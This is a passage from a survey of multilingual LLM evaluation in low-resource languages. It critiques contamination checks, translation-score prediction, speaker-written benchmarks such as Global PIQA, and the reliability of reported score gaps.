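STAMP's threshold gives a false alarm rate of about 5%, so the last six rows show no sign of contamination. Both checks suggest contamination of PAWS-X and MGSM, which date from 2019 and 2022. Their results on FLORES conflict with earlier work, which flagged all seven models it examined. The two sets of results may both be right, because text overlap can show that the sentences were in the training data, while STAMP tests for an effect on performance.

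DCQ recognition is much higher in English than in other languages. It is 45.7% in English and 15.3% on average in the other languages for AfriMGSM, 44.0% and 29.6% for MGSM, and 47.6% and 30.1% for PAWS-X. The lower rates outside English do not necessarily mean that tests in tail languages are mostly uncontaminated.

Both checks are weaker in those languages because they depend on another model's ability to write in them. If Qwen-3.5 writes clumsy or inaccurate paraphrases in Amharic, the score differences between the original and the paraphrases become noisy, and a real effect is harder to detect. STAMP also watermarks the paraphrases with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. This pattern depends on how the text splits into tokens, which is less stable in languages with little data.

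DCQ has a similar problem. GPT-4.1's altered copies differed from the originals by 48.1% in the English part of Global MMLU but by only 5.8% in the Amharic part of AfriMGSM. When all the options are nearly identical, even a model that has memorised the item can hardly pick out the original. In 8 of the 85 language sets, the copies were too similar to the originals for the result to be meaningful. GPT-4.1 can also make the original too easy to spot by misspelling a word or changing the meaning in the copies, so a model may pick the original without having seen it before.

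The quiz also names the test in its prompt, which can sway the answer. Presenting the same 100 English maths problems under the name AfriMGSM instead of MGSM changed the recognition rate by 9.7 points on average and by 23 points for one model. Differences of that size between two languages or two models are therefore weak evidence of contamination.

Both checks test for memorised wording in the test language and are not designed to detect a leak through English. A Yoruba maths problem can pass them even if the model has memorised the English original. A team could avoid this by writing new English questions after the models' training data was collected and translating those. The new questions would be free of leaks at first, but a reader of each language would still need to check the translations.

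## Predicting other abilities from translation scores

Machine-translating a test works only if some system writes the language well and somebody can check the result. Issaka and colleagues propose using translation scores as an easy first indication of a model's other abilities. Translation test sets already exist in hundreds of languages. If a model's translation score in Yoruba predicted its other scores in Yoruba, a tester could estimate those scores from the translation set and run other tests only where needed.

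It is plausible that translation scores predict a model's other abilities in the same language. Studies of multilingual models suggest that the first layers turn text into a representation that many languages share, the middle layers do most of the reasoning on it, and the last layers turn the result into a particular language. If so, a model that translates Yoruba well can convert Yoruba to and from the shared representation, so it should also be able to use its general knowledge and reasoning in Yoruba.

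### Fourteen models and nine benchmarks

Issaka and colleagues tested this idea on 14 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models translated English sentences from FLORES-200, NTREX-128 and WMT24++, which covers 55 languages and dialects. The researchers scored the translations with seven metrics and calculated, for each model, how closely its translation scores in different languages matched its scores on nine benchmarks.

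The figures in the paper's abstract come from one model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Its median correlation was 0.91 when the learned metric xCOMET scored the translations, 0.89 with MetricX, 0.79 with BLEU and only 0.63 with chrF++, the usual score in tail languages. The metrics that predict best are also the least likely to work in tail languages.

Issaka and colleagues chose Phi-4 as a representative case because its results were stable, which probably makes the proposal look better than a random choice would have. They report that the relationship holds on average across model sizes, but it nearly disappeared in the smallest version of Gemma 3. In the 27-billion-parameter version, one learned metric had a correlation of −0.74 with maths scores, so the model tended to do better at maths in the languages it translated worse.

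The table gives Phi-4's median correlation for each benchmark across all metrics and translation sets. The last column covers only low-resource languages, apparently classes 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | Languages shared with FLORES-200 | All languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMMLU (school knowledge, African languages) | 17 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| HellaSwag | 30 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Belebele | 115 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
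| Global MMLU | 14 | 0.78 | None tested |
| TruthfulQA | 31 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| MLQA | 6 | 0.76 | None tested |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.72 | Too few |
| AfriXNLI | 17 | 0.72 | −0.15 |
| INCLUDE | 44 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The strongest result with many languages is for Belebele. Across 115 languages, Belebele scores have a correlation of 0.936 with translation scores from SSA-COMET, a learned metric trained on ratings for African languages.

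### What a correlation across languages shows

If $x_i$ is a model's translation score in language $i$ and $y_i$ is its score on a benchmark in the same language, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over languages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The square, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in the benchmark scores that the best straight line accounts for. For INCLUDE, 0.62² is 0.38, so about 62% of the variance remains unexplained. For MGSM the unexplained share is 48%, and for Belebele at its best it is 12%.

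The 12% of variance that the line leaves unexplained still allows sizable errors. Phi-4's Belebele scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points across languages, so the line's typical error is $20 \times \sqrt{0.12}$, or about 7 points. If the line predicts 50% in some language, the real score is probably between 36% and 64%. This is precise enough to tell a language the model reads well from one it can't read, but not to tell apart two languages with middling scores.

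The correlation is also measured across languages for a single model, so it doesn't show whether a model that translates Lao better than another also answers Lao questions better, which is what someone choosing a chatbot for Lao needs to know.

### Small samples and scores near zero

The AfriMMLU figure of 0.92 depends almost entirely on French and Swahili, although it looks like the best evidence for tail languages. Phi-4 scored 65% in French, which AfriMMLU includes, and 44% in Swahili. In the other 15 languages it scored between 29% and 39%, where guessing would give 25%. xCOMET rated its translations at 0.93 in French, 0.52 in Swahili, and between 0.21 and 0.24 in all the others. The correlation is 0.95 over all 17 languages, but about −0.07 without French and Swahili. The high figure therefore shows that Phi-4 knows French better than Wolof, but not which of the other 15 languages it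 handles better.

In the paper's table of raw scores, the translation scores from Danish onwards are printed one row too low, so French's excellent score appears next to Nigerian Fulfulde. Repeating this calculation with the scores moved back up gives nearly the correlation that the paper reports, so the error is probably only in the printed table.

Some correlations are based on even fewer languages. WMT24++ and AfriMMLU share only French, Swahili and Zulu, and the correlations over these three range from 0.91 to 1.00. With three points, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation above 0.95 about one time in ten. Issaka and colleagues acknowledge that such small samples can inflate the results, but they include these correlations in the medians.

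The MLQA correlations are also high, at 0.93 to 0.98 with MetricX, over six languages. Phi-4 scored between 0% and 3% in all six, so the correlation reflects small differences between very low scores. The MGSM maths scores are also odd. Phi-4 got 39% in Spanish and 29% in Japanese but 6% in Chinese and 2% in Russian, although it scored about 90% on reading in both. The test required an answer without reasoning steps and counted only exact matches, so the model may have failed to give answers in the expected form. In that case, the weak correlation for MGSM is little evidence of whether maths ability follows translation ability.

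### Common causes

A model trained on plenty of text in a language tends to both translate it and read it well. Translation scores could therefore predict reading scores little better than the amount of training text does. Issaka and colleagues list shared training data among the possible explanations for the correlation. Their split by resource class is a partial check, and the correlation with Belebele scores holds in low-resource languages. But their low-resource group includes Telugu and Gujarati, which have far more text than most tail languages. It would be more useful to compare translation scores with a plain count of web pages as predictors, to see how much the translation test adds.

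FLORES-200 and Belebele share passages, so a bad FLORES-200 translation could lower both the translation score and the Belebele score. This problem seems limited, because the learned metrics correlate with Belebele almost as strongly on NTREX-128 sentences (0.91 to 0.93 over 85 languages) as on FLORES-200. The correlations are lower with WMT24++, at 0.71 to 0.85 over 51 mostly larger languages.

The direction of translation matters more. The team tested only translation out of English, which requires a model to write the other language, while Belebele only requires it to read. A model could therefore score poorly on translation and still read the language well enough to be useful. If the argument about layers is right, translation into English would be the more natural predictor for a reading test.

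### Translation as a first screen

Issaka and colleagues suggest first using translation metrics across many languages, then testing particular tasks where the first results justify the cost or the stakes are high. They don't claim that translation can replace other tests, and they warn that declaring a model "good enough" on translation alone could reduce investment in tests that a language's speakers want.

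The proposal makes sense as a screen for failure. If a model writes nonsense in Jinghpaw, there is little point in paying to test its Jinghpaw essays. It is harder to predict other abilities from a good translation score, because INCLUDE tests regional knowledge that translation sets don't require. The screen also needs a trustworthy metric, which most tail languages lack.

### Predicting scores from the features of a language

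An older approach doesn't require any test in the language. Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models*, started with languages in which a model already had scores on some task. They described each language with numbers such as the amount of its text in the model's training data, how many tokens it shares with the language used for fine-tuning, how much its grammar differs from that language's, and how common its features are in the training data. Yoruba, for instance, counts in twenties, which few of the model's other languages do. They then trained a regression to predict the scores from these numbers.

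The team checked the predictions by leaving out all the scores in one language and predicting them from the rest. The average error was about 2 points on XNLI, where scores differ little between languages, and 10 to 15 points on finding names and labelling parts of speech. When the program was also given other scores in the same language, the errors were often about half as large.

*Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* used the encoder-only model mBERT to compare this kind of prediction with machine-translating the test. The table gives the average error in points. The simplest estimate is the model's average score in the other languages.

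| Test | Average of other languages | Machine-translated test | Prediction from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 7.18 | 3.85 | 3.06 |
| XNLI | 5.32 | 2.70 | 3.93 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | 6.89 | 3.42 | 4.53 |
| TyDi QA | 7.82 | 7.77 | 4.73 |

On the first three tests, whose real versions are human translations from English, machine translation did about as well as prediction. For TyDi QA, speakers wrote the questions in their own languages, and the machine-translated test did no better than the plain average. This result favours prediction and is a reason for caution about machine-translated tests, though it comes from a handful of languages and one old model.

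The harder test is to learn from scores in large languages and predict scores in small ones. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did this for 11 tasks, using scores in large languages (classes 4 and 5) to predict scores in small ones (classes 0 to 3). For XLM-R, the programs that learned from one task at a time did worse than the plain average. Programs that learned from all 11 tasks together had about 18% less error than the best single-task program.

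However, the multi-task programs had the low-resource languages' scores on the other ten tasks. To predict a missing Swahili score, for example, they used scores from other Swahili tests. They could not do this for a language with no tests at all. This need for at least one test is also the best argument for using translation as a predictor, since translation is often the only test a tail language has.

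### A held-out test with current models

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions for recent decoder-only models on school maths. The team corrected errors in 100 English question templates from an earlier test, GSM-Symbolic, in which the names and numbers can change. Native speakers then translated and adapted the templates for 14 other languages with the help of language models, and each template produced 20 questions. The team fitted a statistical model that predicted the results from the number of web pages in a language, its grammatical distance from English, the size of the language model and whether it used step-by-step reasoning. The number of web pages mattered more than grammatical distance. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English.

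The team then left out one language at a time and predicted the scores in it. The prediction for a single model was off by 6.0 points on average, about 39% less than when they used the model's average in the other languages. The prediction for the average over all models was off by 3.2 points.

It is easier to predict how hard a language is for models in general than how well a particular model will perform in it. Text volume and grammar explained 92% of the differences between languages that were shared by all models, but only 23% of the differences specific to one model in one language. For example, Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 23% in English, where the prediction was 75%. A speaker choosing between two models needs to know about these model-specific differences. The 92% also matters when interpreting the translation correlations, because it shows how well differences between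 languages can be predicted without testing anything in those languages.

A few questions in the target language help, as long as there are more than one or two.

| Templates used from the missing language | Average error for one model (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 8.38 |
| 5 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 2.73 |

At 60 words per template and 10 cents a word, translating ten templates would cost $60 per language, or $12,000 for 200 languages. That is cheap enough to be worth trying in any tail language that has an available translator.

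None of the 15 languages is far into the tail, though. The ones with the least text include Icelandic and Marathi. The typical language in the study has about 25 million pages in Common Crawl, and a language with 25,000 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that. If the fitted effect of text volume continued that far, a model that scores 80% in the typical language would score about 21% there, but the study includes no language in that range to test this. School maths is also an unusually favourable case, because the right answer doesn't change with the culture.

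*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) predicted how well ability carries over from one language to another, using grammatical features alone. With each language held out in turn, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at about 0.7. This helps in choosing which related language to train on, but it doesn't give a score for any model. *ProxyLM* (2024) instead predicts a large model's scores from those of smaller models, which saves computing but still requires a test to run the smaller models on.

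### Choosing a few questions well

If researchers can afford only ten questions, their choice of questions matters. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is, how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, and how easy it is to guess. If these properties stayed the same after translation, researchers could measure them in English, where testing is cheap, and translate only the most informative questions.

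*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) checked this with about 100 models on MGSM in 11 languages and Global MMLU in seven. Difficulty carried over best, and the power to separate strong from weak models worst. Enevoldsen and colleagues also found that some maths templates are harder in one language than in another, by more than differences between the models would explain. *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) proposes a version of the method that estimates the difficulty of the language separately from that of the content, partly so that testers don't have to run every question in every language. It could also help find translation errors, since a question that is much harder in one language than its content suggests may be badly translated.

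## Tests written or translated by speakers of the languages

Speakers of a language can write test questions, translate existing ones or correct a machine's translation. In each case, at least one person who speaks the language has read the questions and knows whether they make sense. Tests translated only by machine lack this check. Most projects that involve speakers cover between 10 and 50 languages. The largest, Global PIQA, covers 141 language varieties.

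### How volunteers wrote Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) tests common sense, meaning what most speakers of a language know about everyday objects and customs. Each item has a prompt and two possible answers, a format taken from PIQA, an English test from 2020. An item might begin "To eat fufu with soup, you" and offer "pinch off a piece and dip it in the soup" and "grate it over the soup". Random guessing would score 50% on average.

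Tyler Chang and Catherine Arnett announced the project in June 2025 through mailing lists, social media and groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. They offered co-authorship to anyone who submitted at least 100 acceptable items in their own language. More than 350 people from over 65 countries took part without pay, most of them researchers in language technology.

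Of the 146 groups of contributors, 128 drafted their items entirely by hand. One group spent a month adapting sentences it had heard from family and friends. Another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Sixteen groups started from items written by a language model, and the two that reported how many they kept had kept 15% and 22%. A group working on Tamil tried language models and found their questions "consistently inadequate".

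The organisers could not read most of the languages, so they machine-translated every item into English and checked the translations. They dropped about 2,000 of the 31,000 submitted items, mostly because they were trivial or off-topic. They also found two datasets that often had the wrong answer marked as correct. Contributors then reviewed the final items again in 126 of the 136 varieties and changed 7.3% of the items they reviewed. In Malayalam, they replaced 22 items that made no sense. Native speakers had already written or checked all of these items, so even tests by native speakers need a second reader.

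The finished local part has exactly 100 items in each of 136 varieties. The organisers preferred items that mention a local dish, custom or saying, or whose answer varies by region, and these make up about 60% of the total. The team acknowledges that a model can often answer such an item without knowing the custom, because the rest of the text reveals the answer.

Fifteen people answered items in 12 varieties without seeing the answer key. They averaged 95%, and none scored below 91%. A model that scores 95% is therefore about as good as a person on this test. None of the 12 varieties is in resource class 0, so it is unclear how well speakers of the smallest languages would do.

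### The same questions in 131 varieties

The local items differ by language, so their scores can't be compared. The team therefore added a parallel part. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions, each with four possible answers, and avoided mentioning local foods and customs. Gemini, Google's language model, translated the questions into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.

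Some questions could not be translated into every variety. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The team dropped that question and five others, which left 103. The Ekpeye version has two fewer because Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east and west. Urhobo, also from Nigeria, has three basic colour terms, so its translator adapted loan words for blue and yellow.

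The corrections also show how well Gemini wrote each language. Speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question across all varieties, but 132 in Urhobo, 209 in Idoma and 274 in Ekpeye. The Ekpeye speaker must have rewritten most of the text. A project that relied on machine translation alone would have published those drafts as a test. The team has also released the uncorrected versions, so anyone could run a model on both and measure how much bad translation changes its score.

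In most other languages, the wording is still largely Gemini's, which may slightly favour Google's models. Global MMLU avoided using language models as translators for this reason.

### Where the 68-point gap comes from

The abstract of *Global PIQA* reports a gap between languages of up to 68%. This figure comes from the parallel part of the test, which has four options per question. Guessing should score about 25% there, so the gap can reach about 75 percentage points. With two options, guessing should score about 50%, and the gap could hardly exceed 50 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, answered all 103 questions correctly in English and 32% of the 101 in Ekpeye, a difference of 68 points.

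With 101 questions, the 95% margin of error around 32% is about 9 points, so the model's true accuracy in Ekpeye could be 25%, the score expected from guessing, and it may not have understood the questions at all. The 68 points are nearly the whole 75-point distance between a perfect score and guessing.

Five of the seven proprietary models had even larger gaps.

| Model | Best variety | Worst variety | Gap (points) |
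|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Finnish, 99% | Ekpeye, 20% | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Sinhala, 95% | Ekpeye, 18% | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Serbian, 92% | Bambara, 20% | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Norwegian, 96% | Ekpeye, 24% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Peruvian Spanish, 99% | Ekpeye, 28% | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English, 100% | Ekpeye, 32% | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Serbian, 99% | Ekpeye, 33% | 66 |

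Two of the gaps exceed 75 points because the models scored below the chance level. Random guessing on 101 questions gives a score of 20% or less about one time in seven, so bad luck could explain the low scores. The scoring method could too, because it counts any reply without a fixed closing sentence as wrong.

The local part has narrower gaps, as expected with two answer options. Its lowest score for a top model is 59%, in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan. That is also close to the 50% expected from guessing.

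### Small languages with large relatives

The test includes 20 varieties in class 0, and 16 of them have scores on the parallel part. The best score is at least 89% in 13 of these 16, and between 37% and 66% in the other three, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, which are all from Nigeria. Six of the 13 are relatives of Hindi written in the same script, including Braj and Marwari, which both have a best score of 100%.

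This fits the guess by Alastruey and colleagues that models carry over what they learned from a similar language with plenty of data. It also means that a language's resource class is a poor guide to whether models work well in it. Strong models can apparently read Marwari well, even though it is in the same class as Idoma.

The table compares the two parts of the test, using the scores the team lists as best in each language. The corrected columns use the formula from the first section, so 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

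| Language | Class | Parallel part | Local part | Parallel, corrected | Local, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 1 | 32% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Idoma | 0 | 37% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Isoko | 0 | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Urhobo | 0 | 66% | 89% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Lingala | 1 | 92% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 1 | 95% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Braj | 0 | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

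The local figure for Ekpeye is uncertain, because the team's text gives 65% and its table gives 70%.

In Lingala and Malagasy, models did much worse on the local questions, which the team interprets as weaker knowledge of the culture than of the language. A lack of cultural knowledge can't explain the results in Isoko, where the pattern is reversed. A model that understands Isoko well enough to score 96% on the local questions should not miss four in ten of the translated ones, which are simple questions about objects and time. The local Isoko questions may be easy to answer from a few familiar words, or the translated ones may contain errors. Two Isoko speakers could check by answering both sets.

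Averages by resource level hide these differences. On the parallel part, Gemma 4, the best openly available model in the comparison, averaged 91.0% in high-resource varieties and 75.0% in low-resource ones (classes 0 and 1). But the low-resource group includes Norwegian and Cantonese, which the team lists as class 1. Gemma 4 averaged 60.5% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 88.1% in Europe.

### African, American and Turkic languages

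IrokoBench covers 16 African languages. Adelani and colleagues built it by having people translate parts of three English tests: XNLI for inference, MGSM for maths and MMLU for school knowledge. All 16 languages have the same items, so their scores can be compared directly. A model that got about 90% of the inference items right in English scored at least 20 points lower in all 16 languages. *Global PIQA* lists IrokoBench among the translated tests, not the natively written ones.

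AfroBench, by Ojo and colleagues, combines existing datasets for 64 African languages into one suite with 15 tasks, including maths and finding names in a text. This makes it easier to test a model on everything available in, say, Wolof. But the suite has the same faults and gaps as those datasets, so a language with only a translation dataset still gets only a translation score.

AmericasNLI, published by Ebrahimi and colleagues in 2022, translates XNLI, a test in larger languages, into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua and Aymara. The encoder-only model XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, averaged less than 40% in the ten languages, where guessing would give 33%. The same model scored 87% in English in tests by Rajaee and colleagues. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* cites AmericasNLI among works showing that culturally grounded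 tests produce different results from translated ones. Because AmericasNLI is itself translated, it is evidence of a gap between languages but not of the value of local content.

TUMLU and INCLUDE use questions that already existed in the languages they test. TUMLU, by Isbarov and colleagues, has school questions in Turkic languages, including Tatar, Uyghur and Crimean Tatar. INCLUDE has questions from local exams in 44 languages. An exam question from Kazakhstan can be about Kazakh history, which a translated American test would not cover. However, neither test cleanly measures performance gaps between languages, because one country's exams may be harder than another's. INCLUDE scores are better suited to comparing models in one language, as in the Polish study described earlier, where Bielik overtook Qwen2.5 once the questions came from local exams.

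Exams also exist only in languages used in schools. Many tail languages have no written exams, so this source can't supply tests for them.

### Professional translation into 12 Southeast Asian languages

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research project, extended five existing tests to 12 Southeast Asian languages. The tests cover school maths, science, questions about a passage, summarisation and translation. Where a test lacked a language, professional native translators added it. They worked from English, except for the science questions, which came from an Indonesian exam collection. The maths translations cost 16 US cents a word, more than the 10 cents assumed in the cost examples above.

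The team calls Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino high-resource and the other eight languages low-resource. The low-resource group includes Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Ilocano, but also Malay and Cebuano, which are class 3 languages. The table gives the percentage accuracy in English and in the low-resource group, and the gap between them in percentage points. For every model shown, scores in the four high-resource languages fell between the two.

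| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Maths, gap | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Science, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 2.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 96.0 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 7.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 (27B) | 96.0 | 83.8 | 12.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 93.2 | 36.2 | 57.0 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 24.5 | 27.5 |

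The strongest model's gap between English and the low-resource group is less than 3 points in maths and less than 1 in science, while Qwen2.5's gap in maths is 57 points, so the size of the gap depends at least as much on the model as on the language. SEA-LION, which its developers optimised for Southeast Asia, did no better than the general-purpose Gemma 3 in the low-resource group.

In the study, the five proprietary models' scores fell more on questions about a passage than on maths or science. Gemini 3.7 Flash's F1 score, which measures word overlap, fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in the low-resource group. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 73.8 even in English, because it often paraphrased the passage instead of copying its exact words as instructed. The scoring rule makes a strong model look weak even though the translations are sound.

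Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned and summarised better through English than in the target language, especially in low-resource languages. They note that Sundanese, Ilocano and Cebuano, with 60 million speakers in total, were in none of the global tests they reviewed. All three are now in Global PIQA, but only in one of its two parts.

### IndQA and questions chosen for their difficulty

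OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions about Indian culture, from food and film to law and architecture. The company and its partners recruited 261 experts to write the questions in their own languages, including a Telugu screenwriter and a professor who studies Odishan temples. The 12 languages include English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. For each question, the expert also listed points that a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model checks answers against the list.

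OpenAI tested every draft question for IndQA on its strongest models of the time, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the questions that most of these models failed. GPT-5 then scored below 40%, according to the news site Parameter. The score is low partly because of this selection, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 gets most ordinary questions about India wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the method may put its own models at a disadvantage against those of other companies.

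IndQA's questions also differ between languages, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to rank languages. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure the gap in performance between, say, Odia and Hindi. It is more useful for tracking whether one company's models improve. All of its languages have millions of speakers.

### Mathematics in 18 languages

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extends PolyMath, a maths test in 18 mostly high-resource languages, to 18 more. Each language has 500 problems at four levels of difficulty, from school to olympiad maths.

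Most of the new languages are not tail languages, though the team describes them as underrepresented. Twelve, including Hindi, Polish and Turkish, are in classes 3 and 4, and Amharic is in class 2. Only Odia, Tatar, Chuvash, Upper Sorbian and Lower Sorbian are in class 1, and none is in class 0. Upper and Lower Sorbian, spoken in eastern Germany, have about 13,000 and 7,000 native speakers, so they are among the smallest languages with any reasoning test.

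A native speaker with at least a master's degree in maths or computer science chose the translation system and the source language for each new language. For Sorbian, the choice was German and a system built by researchers in Tartu, Estonia. The speakers then checked every problem, and some recruited others to check them again. They revised fewer than 10 of the 500 problems in Hindi and Odia, 440 in Lower Sorbian, 496 in Chuvash and all 500 in Kazakh and Uzbek. Common faults were wrong mathematical terms, clumsy grammar and broken formula code. The team also found wrong answers in the original English test.

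The final score gives harder problems more weight. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the accuracies on the four levels from easiest to hardest,

$$\text{score} = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}$$

If a model solves 80% of the easiest problems, 40% of the next level, 10% of the third and none of the hardest, it scores (80 + 80 + 40 + 0) / 15, or 13.3%. Its unweighted average would be 32.5%.

Across 27 models, scores averaged 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in four high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic. These gaps look small mainly because scores are low everywhere. Many models scored below 10% even in English, so a 5-point drop could halve a score.

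The scores are low partly because Hämmerl and colleagues allowed each model only 2,000 tokens per problem, and many models ran out before they reached an answer. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16.2% in the high-resource languages and 15.7% in the new ones. A strict limit may also hide a gap between languages, since a model that runs out of tokens on a problem in English can't do worse on it in Chuvash. A test with a larger allowance would better measure how much harder maths is in these languages.

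Across a subset of the models, translation quality and maths accuracy had a correlation of 0.45, so translation quality explained about 20% of the variance in maths accuracy. The team found that strong maths results were more closely associated with a general ability to follow instructions.

Hämmerl and colleagues also question whether maths problems, even perfectly translated ones, test something that many speakers need. Nobody teaches university maths in Sorbian or Chuvash, so speakers may never ask a chatbot for an olympiad proof in those languages.

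### Do local tests give different answers?

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that local tests differ from translated ones. They ranked 30 models by their scores on several tests and compared each ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the results for Chinese.

| Test in Chinese | Origin | Rank correlation with voters |
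|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (school and professional knowledge) | Chinese exams | 0.682 |
| Global MMLU (the same kind of knowledge) | Translated from English | 0.487 |
| MMLU (the same kind of knowledge) | Machine-translated from English | 0.473 |
| ARC (school science) | Machine-translated from English | 0.818 |
| MGSM (school maths) | Human translation from English | 0.855 |

Among knowledge tests, the one made in China matched the voters better than the translated one. But two translated tests, of science and maths, matched them better still. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it is local, although Wu and colleagues conclude that translation is not enough and that local tests are crucial.

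The comparison also uses only 30 models, which gives rough 95% ranges of 0.43 to 0.84 for the 0.682 and 0.14 to 0.71 for the 0.473. The difference is somewhat firmer than these overlapping ranges suggest because all the tests used the same models, but it comes from one pair of tests in one language. CMMLU also differs from MMLU in subject mix and difficulty, so its better match may not come from its Chinese origin.

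Chinese is a class 5 language, among the furthest from the tail. Nobody has enough votes from Jinghpaw or Idoma speakers to repeat the comparison in those languages. Global PIQA cites Wu and colleagues for the general claim that local tests match human judgement better, but a single comparison in Chinese doesn't support so general a claim.

Global PIQA offers a second comparison, since most of its languages have both local and translated questions. After correction for guessing, Gemma 4 averaged 0.70 on the local questions and 0.77 on the translated ones, although its uncorrected average was higher on the local questions (84.9% against 82.4%). In Greek, which has plenty of data, the best scores are 98% on the translated questions and 90% on the local ones, or 0.97 and 0.80 after correction.

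Some of this difference is not cultural. People averaged 95% on the local items (0.90 after correction), so a few items are probably ambiguous or wrong. Such items can explain a gap of about 0.1, but not the larger gaps in Lingala and Malagasy. The local questions therefore seem to measure something the translated ones miss, at least in some languages.

### Breadth and validity

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a Microsoft paper, argues that existing tests force a choice between covering many languages and validity. The datasets with the most languages are the most heavily translated and contain the least local content, while those with the most local content cover the fewest languages. Researchers can add a language to a translated test without changing its design, but they need people who know the place to write local questions. The paper considers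 this tension unavoidable and argues that researchers should accept tests that vary from one community to another.

Global PIQA, which is not among the 51 benchmarks in that audit, departs from the pattern. Its local part covers more language varieties than the reading test Belebele, and speakers wrote nearly all of it. But it has far fewer items and tasks than the projects that cover fewer languages.

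| Test | Languages or varieties | Items per language | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA, local part | 136 | 100 | Written by speakers |
| Global PIQA, parallel part | 131 | 103 | Machine drafts corrected by speakers |
| PluraMath | 18 | 500 | Machine drafts corrected by speakers |
| DeepSEA | 12 | About 3,600 in five tasks | Existing data and professional translation |
| IndQA | 12 | About 190 | Written by experts who speak the language |

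Global PIQA covers many languages, but with 100 items in each, a score of 70% has a margin of error of 9 points. It can show that a model fails in Burushaski, but it can't reliably separate two models that score 70% and 77% there. It also tests only one ability, choosing the most sensible of a few short answers. A model could score 95% in Hausa and still write poor Hausa or make mistakes in a long calculation. Scores can be compared between languages only on the parallel part, which is translated from English.

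The project's coverage is also limited. Of its 141 varieties, 56 are in classes 0 and 1, and 13 are varieties of Arabic. All four varieties from the Americas are European languages, and Hawaiian is the only language from Oceania. The project depends on people who have heard of it, have time to spare and usually work in language technology. Many tail languages have no such speaker, and finding one is harder than paying for translation.

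Larger sets are possible where enough people take part. Before the organisers cut every variety to 100 items, the collection had 29,100, including about 1,400 in Yoruba, enough to bring the margin of error for Yoruba below 3 points. The team spent only about $314 to run seven proprietary models on both parts, so cost can hardly be the reason if a developer doesn't publish its scores.

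## Open-ended answers and safety

A Hausa speaker might ask a chatbot what to do about a baby's fever, or how to word a complaint to a landlord. Many different replies would be good, so nobody can write an answer key. Someone who knows Hausa has to read each reply and decide whether the advice is right and a parent would understand it. Advice, writing and conversation are among the main uses of chatbots, but they are the uses researchers test least in tail languages.

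A team creates an answer key once, but people have to grade each new model's open-ended replies. If three speakers each spend two minutes on each of 200 replies, grading one model takes 20 hours in one language and 4,000 hours in 200 languages.

### LLM judges in low-resource languages

An LLM judge grades replies for little more than the cost of computing. Given the question, the reply and a scoring guide, it either scores the reply, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. In English, strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, though they tend to favour longer replies and their own model's replies. A judge returns a score even in a language it can barely read, so the score doesn't show that it understood the reply.

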